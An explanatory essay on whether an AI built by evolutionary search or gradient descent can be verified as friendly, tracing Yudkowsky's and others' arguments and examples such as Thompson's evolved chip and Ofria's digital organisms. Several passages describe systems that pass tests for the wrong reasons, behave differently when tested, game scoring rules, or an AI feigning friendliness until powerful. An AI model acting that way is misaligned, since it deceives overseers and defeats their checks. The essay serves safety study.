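# Can an evolved black-box intelligence be verified as friendly without understanding how intelligence works?

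## What would it mean to verify that an evolved intelligence is friendly?

Friendly AI is a hypothetical machine of general intelligence that would benefit humanity. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term, according to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, and his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) addresses how to design machines with benevolent goals. Almost from the start, people have also asked a narrower question: if an automated search produces a capable machine whose workings nobody designed or understands, can anyone verify that it is friendly? Since about 2000, some researchers have answered no and concluded that people must understand intelligence itself before they can safely build it.

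The question now bears on ordinary AI development, because the companies that lead the field build their systems by search.

### How a search builds a system

Take a legged robot that has to learn to walk, an example from Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that copies the logic of natural selection. The programmer first writes a fitness function, a rule that turns performance into a score. Here the score could be the distance that the robot covers before it falls. The computer then goes round a loop:

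1. It makes a batch of controllers, which are lists of numbers that set how the legs move. The first batch is random.
2. It runs each controller and scores it.
3. It keeps the best scorers and copies them.
4. It makes small random changes to the copies, sometimes mixing two of them, and returns to step 2.

After enough rounds, the robot may walk well. The programmer wrote the scoring rule and the loop, but no step in the loop examines why a controller works. Lehman and colleagues compare this to a breeder pairing the fastest horses. They also describe versions with no written scoring rule, in which programs compete for memory or processor time, so the programmer specifies even less.

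Neural networks are produced by a different kind of search. A neural network is a very large formula that passes numbers through layers of simple units, changing them according to adjustable numbers called weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The developer chooses the network's layout and a loss function, which measures how far the network's output is from the right answer on known examples. A learning algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

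Most such algorithms are forms of gradient descent. At each step the computer works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. It then moves the weight a little way downhill:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

A network with one weight is enough to show how training produces a value that nobody typed in. Let the output be $w$ times the input, and let the only training example have input 2 and right answer 6. Starting from $w = 1$, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope is $2 \times (2 - 6) \times 2 = -16$, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the weight moves up to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the error 5.76. Another step takes the weight to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07. Further steps bring the weight closer to 3,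 which gives the right answer. A large language model is trained in the same kind of way, but with billions of weights. At first the loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and later training uses other scores, such as the approval of human raters.

Today's leading systems come from this second kind of search. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes neural networks as the technology behind the most capable AI, and adds that the company designs the rules of training but not the particular behaviours that emerge. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of April 2025, compares the work to growing a plant. The grower picks the species, the water, the light and the trellis, and the exact shape of the plant is still unpredictable. (Dario Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic.)

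Evolution tries changes blindly, while gradient descent calculates them. This makes gradient descent much faster, but it makes much less difference to what the maker knows at the end. With either method, the maker writes the scoring rule and the search procedure but doesn't design the mechanism that the search finds. "Evolved", in the loose sense of the question, covers systems made by either method, which can also be called "search-built".

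### What friendliness asks for

A system is friendly if pursuing its goals is good for people, including in situations its makers never foresaw. Researchers today more often say "aligned", which means nearly the same thing. A system's goals here are the outcomes its actions tend to bring about across many situations.

Most of the difficulty comes from unforeseen situations. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) illustrate this in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* with a toaster and a chess computer. The designer of a toaster pictures bread and a heating element and makes the toaster safe for that, but it may catch fire if someone puts cloth in it. The designer of a machine with one job can at least hope to think of nearly everything. But the programmers of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not foresee its moves, and a program whose moves they could have written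 out in advance would have played no better than they did. They could be confident only that its moves tended towards positions that the rules of chess count as wins. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that one has to verify what a general AI is trying to do, since nobody can check its behaviour in every setting.

Chess makes the comparison look stronger than it is, though, because its rules define a win exactly. An exact statement of the property to verify is called a specification, and nobody has written one for "good for people".

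### Black boxes, and what it helps to open them

A black box is a system that people know only by its inputs and outputs. Its owner may keep its inner workings secret, or they may be visible but nobody can understand them.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access that an outside examiner might have. With black-box access, the examiner can send inputs and study the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs), the gradients, and the ability to train the system further. Grey-box access covers the range between the two. "Outside-the-box" access covers material beyond the system itself, such as its training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

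White-box access to a system exposes its inner workings without making them understandable. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that researchers can have every weight of an image-recognition network and compute anything they like about its inner workings, yet still be unable to say how it tells a cat from a dog.

Access to a system's internals is still useful to an examiner who doesn't understand how the system works. Casper and colleagues argue that an examiner with the gradients can search far more efficiently for inputs that make the system fail than one who has to guess at them, and that further training can reveal dormant harmful capabilities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box evidence as the minimum for any audit, because it is concrete evidence about the system being examined and how that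 system would behave in practice. However, test results show how the system would behave in practice only if it behaves the same way under test as in use. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" when a system's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested.

### Three grades of verification

Verification is a procedure that gives justified confidence that a system has some property. Bostrom and Yudkowsky require that the procedure never pass an unsafe AI, but engineers often accept a weaker standard.

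A mathematical proof shows that a property holds for every case in a stated range. For example, someone might prove that a robot's controller never drives the knee motor past its limit, whatever the sensors read. But the proof covers only the property as written, and only the mathematical model of the robot. If the real knee is looser than the one in the model, the proof does not apply to it.

Statistical assurance comes from trials. The engineer runs the robot over a thousand randomly chosen stretches of ground and estimates how often it will fall on ground of that kind. This method is very attractive for search-built systems because it requires no understanding of the mechanism. However, the estimate is only valid for ground like that sampled in the trials.

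Verification could also mean making what safety engineers call a safety case, an argument from mixed evidence such as trials, proofs about some of the parts, inspection, experience with similar machines, and physical containment. A safety case can be very strong or nearly worthless, depending on its weakest necessary step, so it has no fixed place on a scale between trials and proof.

Friendliness is hard to verify by any of these methods. A proof needs a specification of friendliness, which nobody has. Trials need a sample of the situations the system will face, some of which nobody has thought of. A reasoned case can rely on less, but it still needs a premise that links good behaviour in tested situations to good behaviour in untested ones. The obvious candidate is a premise about what goes on inside the system, which is why understanding matters to the dispute.

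### Three things that people call understanding

Dog breeders have long known that breeding from the calmest animals tends to produce calmer puppies. This knowledge gives them a good deal of control, even though they gained it without knowing anything about how a dog's brain works. Knowing which processes in one particular dog's brain keep it from biting is a second kind of knowledge, and knowing what makes any brain intelligent, whether a dog's, an octopus's or a person's, is a third.

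AI has a counterpart to each. The breeder's knowledge corresponds to *knowledge of the training process*, and we have a lot of that for neural networks. Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students can understand this code fully, but not the millions of weights that training produces. They suspect that size is part of the reason. Three rules are enough to never lose at noughts and crosses, despite its 255,168 possible games, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. A network that has learned from a complicated world may have no short description, even if the code that trained it is short.

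Even the training process is only partly understood. Stein and Raidl distinguish the opacity of the finished network from "learning opacity", the lack of understanding of how the weights change during training. People who wrote all of the training code still struggle to explain some of what happens when it runs. One example is "grokking", where a network suddenly begins to do well on new examples long after it has mastered its training examples. Stein and Raidl attribute learning opacity to features that training shares with complex natural systems, such as sensitivity to starting values, and they think some of it may be impossible to remove.

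*Mechanistic understanding* is knowledge of how one finished system's parts cause its behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines it by whether people can use it to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some practical goal such as controlling the network better. A claim to "understand" a network may mean either of these very different achievements. The review describes a small network that researchers trained to do clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network learned to use Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, rather than add and carry as a person would. The researchers knew the training procedure and the arithmetic from the start, but they worked out the network's method only after training it.

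A *theory of intelligence* would explain, in general, why certain processes produce intelligent behaviour, whatever system they run in. It is further from daily practice than the other two. *Hyper-Representations* (2024) lists three ways to learn about a neural network: examining its behaviour, the factors that produced it (such as the training settings), and its weights. Each is a way to study particular networks, and someone could pursue it for years without a theory of intelligence.

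### Four claims that often travel together

People who say that an evolved black box cannot be verified as friendly may mean one or more of the following.

1. Behaviour alone cannot verify that a system is friendly.
2. No available method can verify that a search-built system is friendly.
3. Building a safe intelligence requires a causal understanding of how it works.
4. That understanding must take the form of a general theory of intelligence, and it must come before the building.

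Claim 2 is much stronger than claim 1 because it also rules out proof, inspection of the weights and every combination of evidence. Because claim 2 is limited to available methods, it could be true now and false in ten years, whereas claim 1, if true, will probably always be true.

Claim 3 shifts from checking an intelligence to building one. The reasoning behind it, given in Yudkowsky's (2006) draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, is that engineers can vouch for a chip that multiplies because they deliberately pick designs they understand. Claim 2 does not by itself imply claim 3, because even if no present method works, someone might invent one that needs no causal understanding, such as a proof technique that works through the weights mechanically. Claim 3 also doesn't specify what kind of causal understanding is needed, so a full mechanistic account of one finished network, worked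 out after training, would satisfy it.

Claim 4 closes that loophole by adding two requirements, generality and order. Yudkowsky's *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) comes close to stating this claim when it says AI builders must first work out what intelligence is. It also grants that evolving an AI would eventually succeed, given enough computing power, so the dispute is over whether anyone could predict a good outcome.

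One can accept claim 1 and reject claim 4, as Amodei more or less does. He thinks that talking to a model is an unreliable way to find out whether it deceives people, rather like asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but it isn't enough for a verdict. He proposes a "brain scan" of the finished model that would have a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or to seek power, and in 2025 he bet that such a tool would exist within five to ten years. His position is coherent even if he loses the bet, because it is possible to look beyond behaviour without a theory of intelligence, as a vet does when he finds the tumour that makes a dog bite.

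A defender of claim 4 can answer that the vet relies on general knowledge about brains, gathered from many animals, and that nobody could recognise a deceptive goal among billions of weights without some general idea of what a goal looks like in a mechanism. That seems fair, but it shows only that a reader of networks needs some general concepts. It does not show that the reader needs a complete theory, or that the concepts must come before the networks. Several researchers expect the theory to come from studying networks that people have already built. Sharkey and colleagues hope that such study will reveal general laws about the mechanisms of minds. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a post about the same OpenAI research on sparse circuits, suggests that fully interpreting even one model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, could greatly help develop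 a theory of cognition.

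## What is the argument that intelligence must be understood first?

An early version of the argument appears in the archive of the Extropians list, an email forum for people who hoped that technology would transform human life. In September 2000, its members were discussing why an AI would want to be friendly, and J. R. Molloy thought selective breeding would make it so. Molloy (2000) proposed letting AIs compete, so that the winners became more intelligent with each generation, and terminating any that showed unfriendly tendencies. He pointed out that people aren't allowed to do this with children but could simply cull AIs. In a later message, he added that developers would make millions of copies of one AI and let only the friendliest reproduce. He expected that by the time their descendants surpassed human intelligence, many generations of culling would have made them more trustworthy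 than any person.

Eugene Leitl, another member, replied within hours. Leitl (2000) agreed that evolution was the simplest route to a robust intelligence, but not that culling would make it safe. People would copy a useful AI widely and run it for a long time, and sooner or later it would either "express its hidden malignant tendency" or mutate into something dangerous. The cull would have missed the hidden fault, whereas the mutation could make a sound AI dangerous after it had passed.

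In a longer message, Leitl asked how Molloy would supervise a billion AIs and guarantee that none would be hostile in any possible situation. He admitted that he had no idea how himself. He also noted that the AIs would have come about through competition to reproduce, which makes the cull another round of the same selection rather than an independent check on it.

Leitl asked Molloy whether he had never been bitten by a dog, not even a sick or maltreated one. Dogs are a fair test of the plan, since people have bred them for docility for thousands of years. Most dogs are safe with most people, but some still bite when they are ill or badly treated, so culling achieves a great deal without guaranteeing safety. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm one bad specimen can do. Leitl expected the harm from an AI to be enormous, because he thought people could probably contain one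 with the intelligence of a dog, but not one clever enough to be really useful. In his view, an advanced AI is useful partly because people can't predict what it will do, since otherwise a simple algorithm could do its work.

Molloy answered that his neighbour's children were unpredictable too. Later that month he made a better point, that AI would pass through many stages before reaching human level and people could remove the unfriendly prototypes along the way. This would work if unfriendliness were visible early. But an AI too weak to gain anything by hostility might behave exactly like a friendly one, in which case people would not know to remove it.

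Yudkowsky, who took part in the same thread, was more hopeful than Leitl at the time. Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that if all ultimate goals are arbitrary, a superintelligence should do what people ask "for lack of anything better to do". But he was already avoiding evolutionary methods, and Leitl guessed that this was because they were extremely unlikely to produce a friendly intelligence.

### What Yudkowsky said about evolved minds in 2001

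In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky treated natural evolution as trial and error without foresight. If someone repeatedly copied an AI, mutated the copies blindly and kept whichever played the best chess, he expected selection to strip out every feature that didn't help win the current game. The AI would acquire something like an instinct for protecting its pawns but none for protecting its own memory, which nothing in the game threatens. It would also lose any larger purpose it started with, because an AI that wants to win for the sake of some further goal plays no better than one that just wants to win, and the second is simpler. He thought that with enough computing power, perhaps $10^{25}$ operations a second, this process might produce a superintelligence, though probably not a friendly one.

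His general rule is that evolution preserves a feature only if the tests select for it. An AI that can adapt its concern for people to circumstances will keep that ability only if the tests present varied circumstances, and he doubted that any self-contained test could be as varied as the world.

He considered undirected evolution unsafe and could think of no way to make it acceptable, but he thought directed evolution "might be made to work". The project would have to start from an AI that was already friendly, shield its goals from mutation, test for friendliness as well as skill, and screen each mutation before it took effect. He still thought this less safe than letting a friendly AI improve itself, and his institute had no plans to try it.

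The AIs check each mutation with a tenth of their computing capacity and then again with all of it. Yudkowsky supposes that for every fault both checks miss, the full check would catch about a thousand that the weaker one missed. So if the full check never finds anything the weaker one missed, probably nothing has got through. If it ever does, the project should stop.

This inference is sound if faults range continuously from blatant to subtle, but it fails for faults that neither check tests for. A weak spelling checker and a strong one may both pass a letter full of lies. Yudkowsky describes such a fault a few pages later. A mature AI whose friendliness had failed would probably realise that it should feign friendliness until it was powerful enough not to need to. His proposed safeguard was a "flight recorder", a complete log of the AI's inputs from which people could reconstruct its state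 at any past moment and search for the thought of hiding something. But the log would help only if those people could recognise that thought.

The 2001 text is also limited because the directed evolution Yudkowsky describes starts with a friendly AI and tries to keep it friendly. Someone who has only a search and a scoring rule has no friendly AI to start from.

### The 2008 chapter and the story of the tanks

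Yudkowsky had become less accommodating by the time he wrote *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* that circulated in draft from 2006. In it, Yudkowsky (2008) calls evolutionary programming intrinsically unsuited to building a friendly AI. He writes that evolved code usually does what its makers asked in the circumstances they tested, but "may also do something else on the side". He adds that neural networks are opaque and hard to make transparent afterwards, and that the people who developed them were not thinking about friendliness.

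Part of his reasoning depends on a particular picture of AI. He expected a friendly AI to rewrite itself over and over, and each rewrite would have to preserve its goal exactly. Suppose that a rewrite keeps the goal intact with probability $p$, and that nobody repairs the damage when it doesn't. Then the chance that the goal survives $n$ independent rewrites is

$$p^n$$

which for $p = 0.99$ and $n = 100$ is about 0.37. A method that is right most of the time is therefore no good for this purpose. Someone who doesn't expect AIs to rewrite themselves can set this calculation aside, but the worry about untested circumstances remains.

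The chapter illustrates that worry with a story. The US Army wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each set and tested it on the other half, and it classified every test photograph correctly. The Pentagon then tried the network, and it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

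Yudkowsky notes that the story may be apocryphal, because he could find no first-hand report of it. It is therefore not evidence that such a failure ever happened, but it shows how a careful test could fail. "Tank" and "cloudy" fit the training photographs equally well, so the researchers could have tested the network on another thousand photographs taken on the same days without finding out which one it had learned to detect.

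Yudkowsky then applied this point to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard suggested that machines could first learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that designers could then build what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky asked what would stop such a machine from filling the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is powerful, it can manufacture whatever its recogniser counts as a smile, and by then people may be unable to correct it.

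In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, with one algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* quotes Hibbard's further objection that a superintelligence would recognise facial expressions better than people do, so pictures of smiley faces would certainly not fool it. Yudkowsky replies that generalising from examples to new cases is a different problem from telling two things apart, which is trivial because a program can distinguish any two photographs by comparing their pixels.

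Yudkowsky is right that an AI could know a molecular smiley is not a happy person and still pursue the smiley, if that is what its training had made it value. But Hibbard also had reason to say that the tank analogy does not cover reinforcement learning in general, because the tank network learned once and then stopped, while a reinforcement learner can keep receiving correction. By 2004 he had replaced his proposal with one in which people's expressions of agreement train the machine to recognize happiness. The disagreement is then about whether people will notice the error while they can still correct it.

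### Predicting the goal without predicting the actions

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky addresses the general hope of building AI without understanding how it works. He lists five ways people expect to do this, including waiting for the Internet to become intelligent and programming in a vast number of common-sense facts. He grants that evolution would eventually work, though it might take a computer the size of the Moon, and that copying a brain neuron by neuron would too. But he argues that someone who built an AI without understanding it could not rule out that it would "go out and slaughter orphans".

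Brain copying poses a problem for that claim. If someone accurately copied the brain of a kind and honest woman, her friends could reasonably expect the copy to be kind and honest too, at least at first. They could base this on their knowledge of her and of people in general, without a theory of intelligence. This suggests that similarity to a well-known kind of mind can partly substitute for the understanding that Yudkowsky says is needed. Similarity helps much less with an AI produced by evolution or training, because its mind may not resemble anyone's.

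Bostrom and Yudkowsky's 2011 chapter clarifies what people would have to know. Deep Blue's programmers, unlike a toaster's designer, had to rely on knowing what its moves were for. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also describe an aeroplane engineer who admits he has no idea how his plane will fly, whether by flapping its wings, filling itself with helium or some method he hasn't imagined, but assures everyone that the design is very safe.

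The engineer sounds absurd, but the makers of a friendly AI would also have to say that they didn't know what it would do, only that it would be good. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that it is hard to see what other guarantee anyone could give for a general intelligence, since it will find solutions that its makers did not foresee. The makers would differ from the engineer in having a reason to believe their guarantee. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that inspecting the AI's design might verify that it was searching for solutions that people would call ethical.

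How easily people can inspect a system depends on how they made it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose program rejects black mortgage applicants even though it is not given their race. If the program is a complicated neural network or the product of directed evolution, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. If it is a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of explicit questions, an auditor may discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who grew up in poor areas.

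### The argument step by step

None of these texts contains the whole argument, but together they supply the following steps.

1. A search keeps a system because of how it scores in the situations it is tried in, whatever the reason for the score.
2. Systems with different goals can score equally well in those situations and behave differently elsewhere.
3. A general intelligence will meet situations that no test covered, and it may behave well in a test because it is a test.
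4. So good behaviour during search and testing does not verify that a search-built system is friendly (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. To verify friendliness, people therefore need evidence about what the system is trying to do that goes beyond its behaviour.
6. Nobody can now get enough of that evidence about a capable search-built system, whether by proof, by inspection or by combining several methods.
7. So no available method can verify that such a system is friendly (from 4, 5 and 6).
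8. People can get that evidence only about an intelligence that they have designed from a general theory of how intelligence works.
9. People may be unable to correct a mistake about a powerful enough system, so they have to verify it before they let it act.
10. So a general theory of intelligence has to come before a safe intelligence (from 8 and 9).

Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps.

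| Step in the argument | Evidence that bears on it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: search can reward the wrong goal | Cases from biology, digital evolution and machine learning | Wrong goals turn out to be rare, or more varied training removes them |
| 3: tests miss situations, or the system recognises them as tests | The statistics of rare failures, and experiments on AI systems under test | Behaviour in tests reliably matches behaviour in use |
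| 5 and 6: people need evidence beyond behaviour and cannot get enough | Attempts to prove properties of networks and to read their internals | A method finds hidden goals in systems where researchers have planted them |
| 8: only design from a theory can supply the evidence | The history of other technologies, and work on theories of intelligence | People made other complex things safe before they could explain them |
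| 9: there may be no chance to correct a mistake | Experience with containment and gradual release | Failures show up while they are still small |

Leitl's messages contain most of the first four steps, and his remarks on containment anticipate the ninth. The 2008 chapter adds the sixth step and comes close to the eighth. It ends with the claim that intelligence must stop being a mystery of any kind, and that people must create AI as "the exact application of an exact art".

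The argument depends most on its eighth step, which has the least support in these texts. The aeroplane example doesn't show that an inspector couldn't learn what a finished machine is trying to do, even if nobody designed it. If the eighth step fails, the argument can still reach its seventh, that no available method is good enough. That would be a serious conclusion for anyone about to switch on such a system, but it wouldn't show that a theory has to come first.

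### What the success of neural networks showed

In 2008, Yudkowsky made a claim about safety and also doubted whether neural networks would ever work. People who argue over his record often fail to distinguish the two.

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, an acquaintance asks Yudkowsky whether he is using neural networks, and he replies, "I think emphatically not." He lists five hopeful schemes for building AI and says that two will work. Buying a computer as powerful as the brain and running the best available neural networks on it is not one of the two. He compares people who build AI without a theory to someone who wants a flying machine and knows only that birds fly, and he says such a person needs the concept of aerodynamic lift. In another post from the same year, he wrote that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years, but that this alone settled nothing.

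Companies have since built very capable neural networks without an agreed theory of intelligence. His defenders say that he never called this impossible. They read him as arguing that the resemblance between artificial networks and brains is a bad reason for confidence, and they think his main mistake was about timing. The text allows that reading, since he grants that the belief that AI can be built without understanding is "not necessarily false". But a reader in 2008 would surely have concluded, wrongly, that neural networks would disappoint.

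In the essay, he makes a separate claim about safety when he tells the acquaintance that even if people could build AI without understanding it, they could not predict a positive outcome. The success of neural networks shows that people could build AI this way, but not that anyone can predict the outcome.

His critics do have an indirect objection. He argued that people who didn't understand intelligence had no right to expect their machines to work, but the machines worked. His argument that such people have no right to expect their machines to be friendly follows much the same reasoning, so critics can question why it should be trusted this time. The Montgolfier brothers also succeeded with a wrong theory. They built the first hot-air balloon to carry people, but they believed that smoke made it rise.

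The best answer to the balloon example is that the brothers could see whether the balloon went up. Trial and error can produce a capable AI without a theory because poor performance is visible. If a network translates badly, it gets a bad score, and its makers change something and try again. Unfriendliness that appears only in unforeseen situations doesn't lower the score, so they don't know to correct it. The claim that safety requires a theory can therefore survive the failure of the prediction that capability requires one, but only for hidden failures. If an AI insults its users or gives them dangerous advice, its makers can see the problem and train it out without a theory, much as breeders did with snappish dogs.

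Neural networks have also changed how much the older examples prove. Current language models can explain at length the difference between a happy person and a picture of a smile, although nobody gave them a definition of happiness. In 2008 it was reasonable to wonder whether a machine trained on examples would grasp that difference. People who worried that an AI would not understand what its makers meant now have to argue that it might understand and still not care. This worry is narrower and harder to settle by asking the AI questions.

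### AIs that people grow

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the argument for a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say that modern AIs are "grown", meaning that engineers understand the training but not the mind it produces. They argue that training an AI to behave as its makers want does not make it want what its makers want. They compare this to human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who like sweet things and use contraception.

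The book's account of how search can go wrong is much the same as the 2001 account, except that gradient descent replaces blind mutation, but the advice has changed more. The 2008 chapter described a nightmare scenario in which powerful, widely available techniques could produce an unfriendly AI but could not be used to make a friendly one. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is roughly the situation now, and they call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Amodei, who also compares developing AI to growing something, concludes instead that researchers should hurry to learn how to interpret the systems they have.

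Calling for a halt requires less of this argument than demanding a theory of intelligence first. The call depends on two claims: that no available method can verify a superintelligence built by search, and that people would get no second try. People can call for a halt without deciding whether a general theory, or a good enough way of reading finished networks, would one day make it safe to continue.

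## Why can a system built by search pass its tests for the wrong reasons?

A search selects candidates by their test scores, so it can't distinguish between two that behave identically in every test, even if they work differently inside.

Gradient descent is also guided only by the score, even though it works out how each weight affects that score. With a squared error, a network that gives the right answer on every training example has a loss of zero, and the slope of the loss is zero for every weight. Training then leaves the weights unchanged, whatever rule the network uses to get its answers.

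### Counting the rules that pass

Suppose that an electronic doorkeeper has to decide whom to let in, and that there are only 30 kinds of visitor. A rule for the doorkeeper is a list of 30 answers, each yes or no, so there are $2^{30}$ possible rules, a little over a billion. The owner tests the doorkeeper on 20 kinds of visitor. A rule that passes must give the right answer for those 20, but it can give either answer for each of the other ten. The number of rules that pass is therefore

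$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

Only one of the passing rules is right about all 30 visitors. Another ten make a single mistake, and one is wrong about every visitor the owner didn't test. On average, the passing rules get five of the ten untested visitors wrong, which is no better than tossing a coin. Testing one more kind of visitor would halve the number of passing rules to 512, but the owner would have to test all 30 to get down to one.

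The 20 tests would be useless as a guide to the other ten visitors if the search picked at random among the 1,024 rules that pass. But most of those rules are arbitrary lists with no pattern, and real searches favour some kinds of rule over others. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data even when nobody penalises complicated ones.

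A preference for simple rules can change the result. Suppose the search considers only 1,000 simple rules, such as "open to anyone with a key", and one of them is right. If the wrong rules' answers are unrelated to the right ones, each wrong rule has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing all 20 tests ($2^{20}$ is 1,048,576). The chance that any of the 999 wrong rules passes is then about one in a thousand, so a rule that passes is almost certainly right.

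The same 20 tests can be nearly worthless or nearly conclusive, depending on what the search favours. However, the second calculation assumes that wrong rules pass only by luck. If the visitors with keys in the test were also the ones in uniform, the rule "open to anyone in uniform" would pass every time, much as detecting cloudy weather passed for detecting tanks in Yudkowsky's story. Researchers call this a failure of identifiability, because the evidence could not distinguish the right rule from the wrong one, even in principle.

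### A chip that used more than its wiring

Evolved electronics provide a well-documented example. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment on a chip made of small logic cells, whose functions and connections a computer can reset. Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, used a corner of the chip with 100 cells, configured by 1,800 bits. He wanted a circuit to output five volts for one of two tones, 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and zero volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but he didn't provide one. The cells react within nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones.

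The search started from 50 random settings. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order, and scored it by how much its average output differed between them. A quirk of the measurement gave some credit to circuits that merely copied the input to the output. The search would have got stuck on these circuits, so Thompson adjusted the formula until they scored zero. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

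Thompson then held cells at constant values, leaving each one fixed if the circuit worked as well without it. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, so an engineer checking the circuit diagram would have removed them, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson fixed them. He suggests that they affected neighbouring cells through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

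The circuit also depended on the temperature and on which part of the chip it used. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree temperature range that occurred during the search. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows on a cool evening, the output for one of the tones began to flicker. When he loaded the same settings onto a different part of the chip, the score fell by about 7%.

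These failures are mild, and in one respect the circuit did more than was required. Although it had been exposed to only two tones, it treated every frequency he tried above 4.5 kHz like the higher tone and every one below 1.6 kHz like the lower. It worked less well at new temperatures and in a new place on the chip, and its score did not show that it would handle new frequencies better than these other changes.

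Thompson had deliberately left the search free to exploit any physical effect. To make later circuits less fragile, he proposed evolving them on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He warned that this was not certain to work, because nobody could expose the circuits to every combination of conditions.

Engineers who later analysed the circuit never fully identified the effect that does the timing. But they found that each high half of the input wave resets the whole circuit, and this partial understanding was enough to show that the circuit is unlikely to fail after working correctly for a long time.

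### Organisms that stopped copying themselves under test

Thompson's chip had never been exposed to other conditions. A population can also adapt to the test itself. Charles Ofria found this in an experiment that Lehman and colleagues report from his own account. Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. An organism that performs certain tasks gets to run its code faster, and so copies itself faster. Ofria wanted to see how the organisms coped with frequent mutations, so he had to stop them from getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured how quickly the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

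Replication rates held steady for a while and then, to Ofria's surprise, began to rise. He discovered that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. Mutants that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs passed the test, then copied themselves quickly in the main population. They didn't need to recognize a test, because a mutation that happened to make an organism stop on those inputs let it escape deletion and leave descendants.

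Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that made them faster. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow during its test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates down each line of descent, instead of relying on a separate test, and deleting any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors.

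Researchers now look for evaluation awareness in language models, and Ofria's organisms show that a system doesn't have to be clever to behave misleadingly under test. The organisms are also some evidence against the view that only understanding can help, because Ofria solved his problem without working out how their code recognised the test. That worked because replication rate is easy to measure while the organisms are running normally, whereas nobody knows how to measure friendliness that way.

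Lehman and colleagues collected many other cases, and they don't all have the same cause. In one, a program that repairs other programs had to fix a faulty sorting routine. It made the routine always return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. The scoring rule was at fault, and a better one would have rejected the empty list.

In another case, the scoring rule was sound but the trials were flawed. Researchers wanted to evolve networks that could learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks ignored nearly everything they could sense. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of what had last been right. This strategy stopped working once the researchers shuffled the order.

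The collection can't show how common such failures are, since its organisers picked the best stories from 90 submissions and researchers could only send in failures they had noticed.

### Minds with aims of their own

A tone detector has no real aims, so for an example of a search producing something that makes plans, people usually turn to human beings, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. Natural selection favours whatever gets the most copies of an organism's genes into later generations, but people care about food, friends, sex and comfort, and few care how common their genes are. For most of human history, people who wanted sex tended to have children whether or not they wanted them, so there was little selection pressure for a separate wish for descendants. Contraception separates sex from having children, and a couple who use it can be very good at planning their lives while passing on few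 or no copies of their genes.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest why evolution didn't make people want descendants above all. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Avoiding the injury because it hurts takes much less computation. Early humans also had no way to learn that genes exist, so the idea would have had to be inborn.

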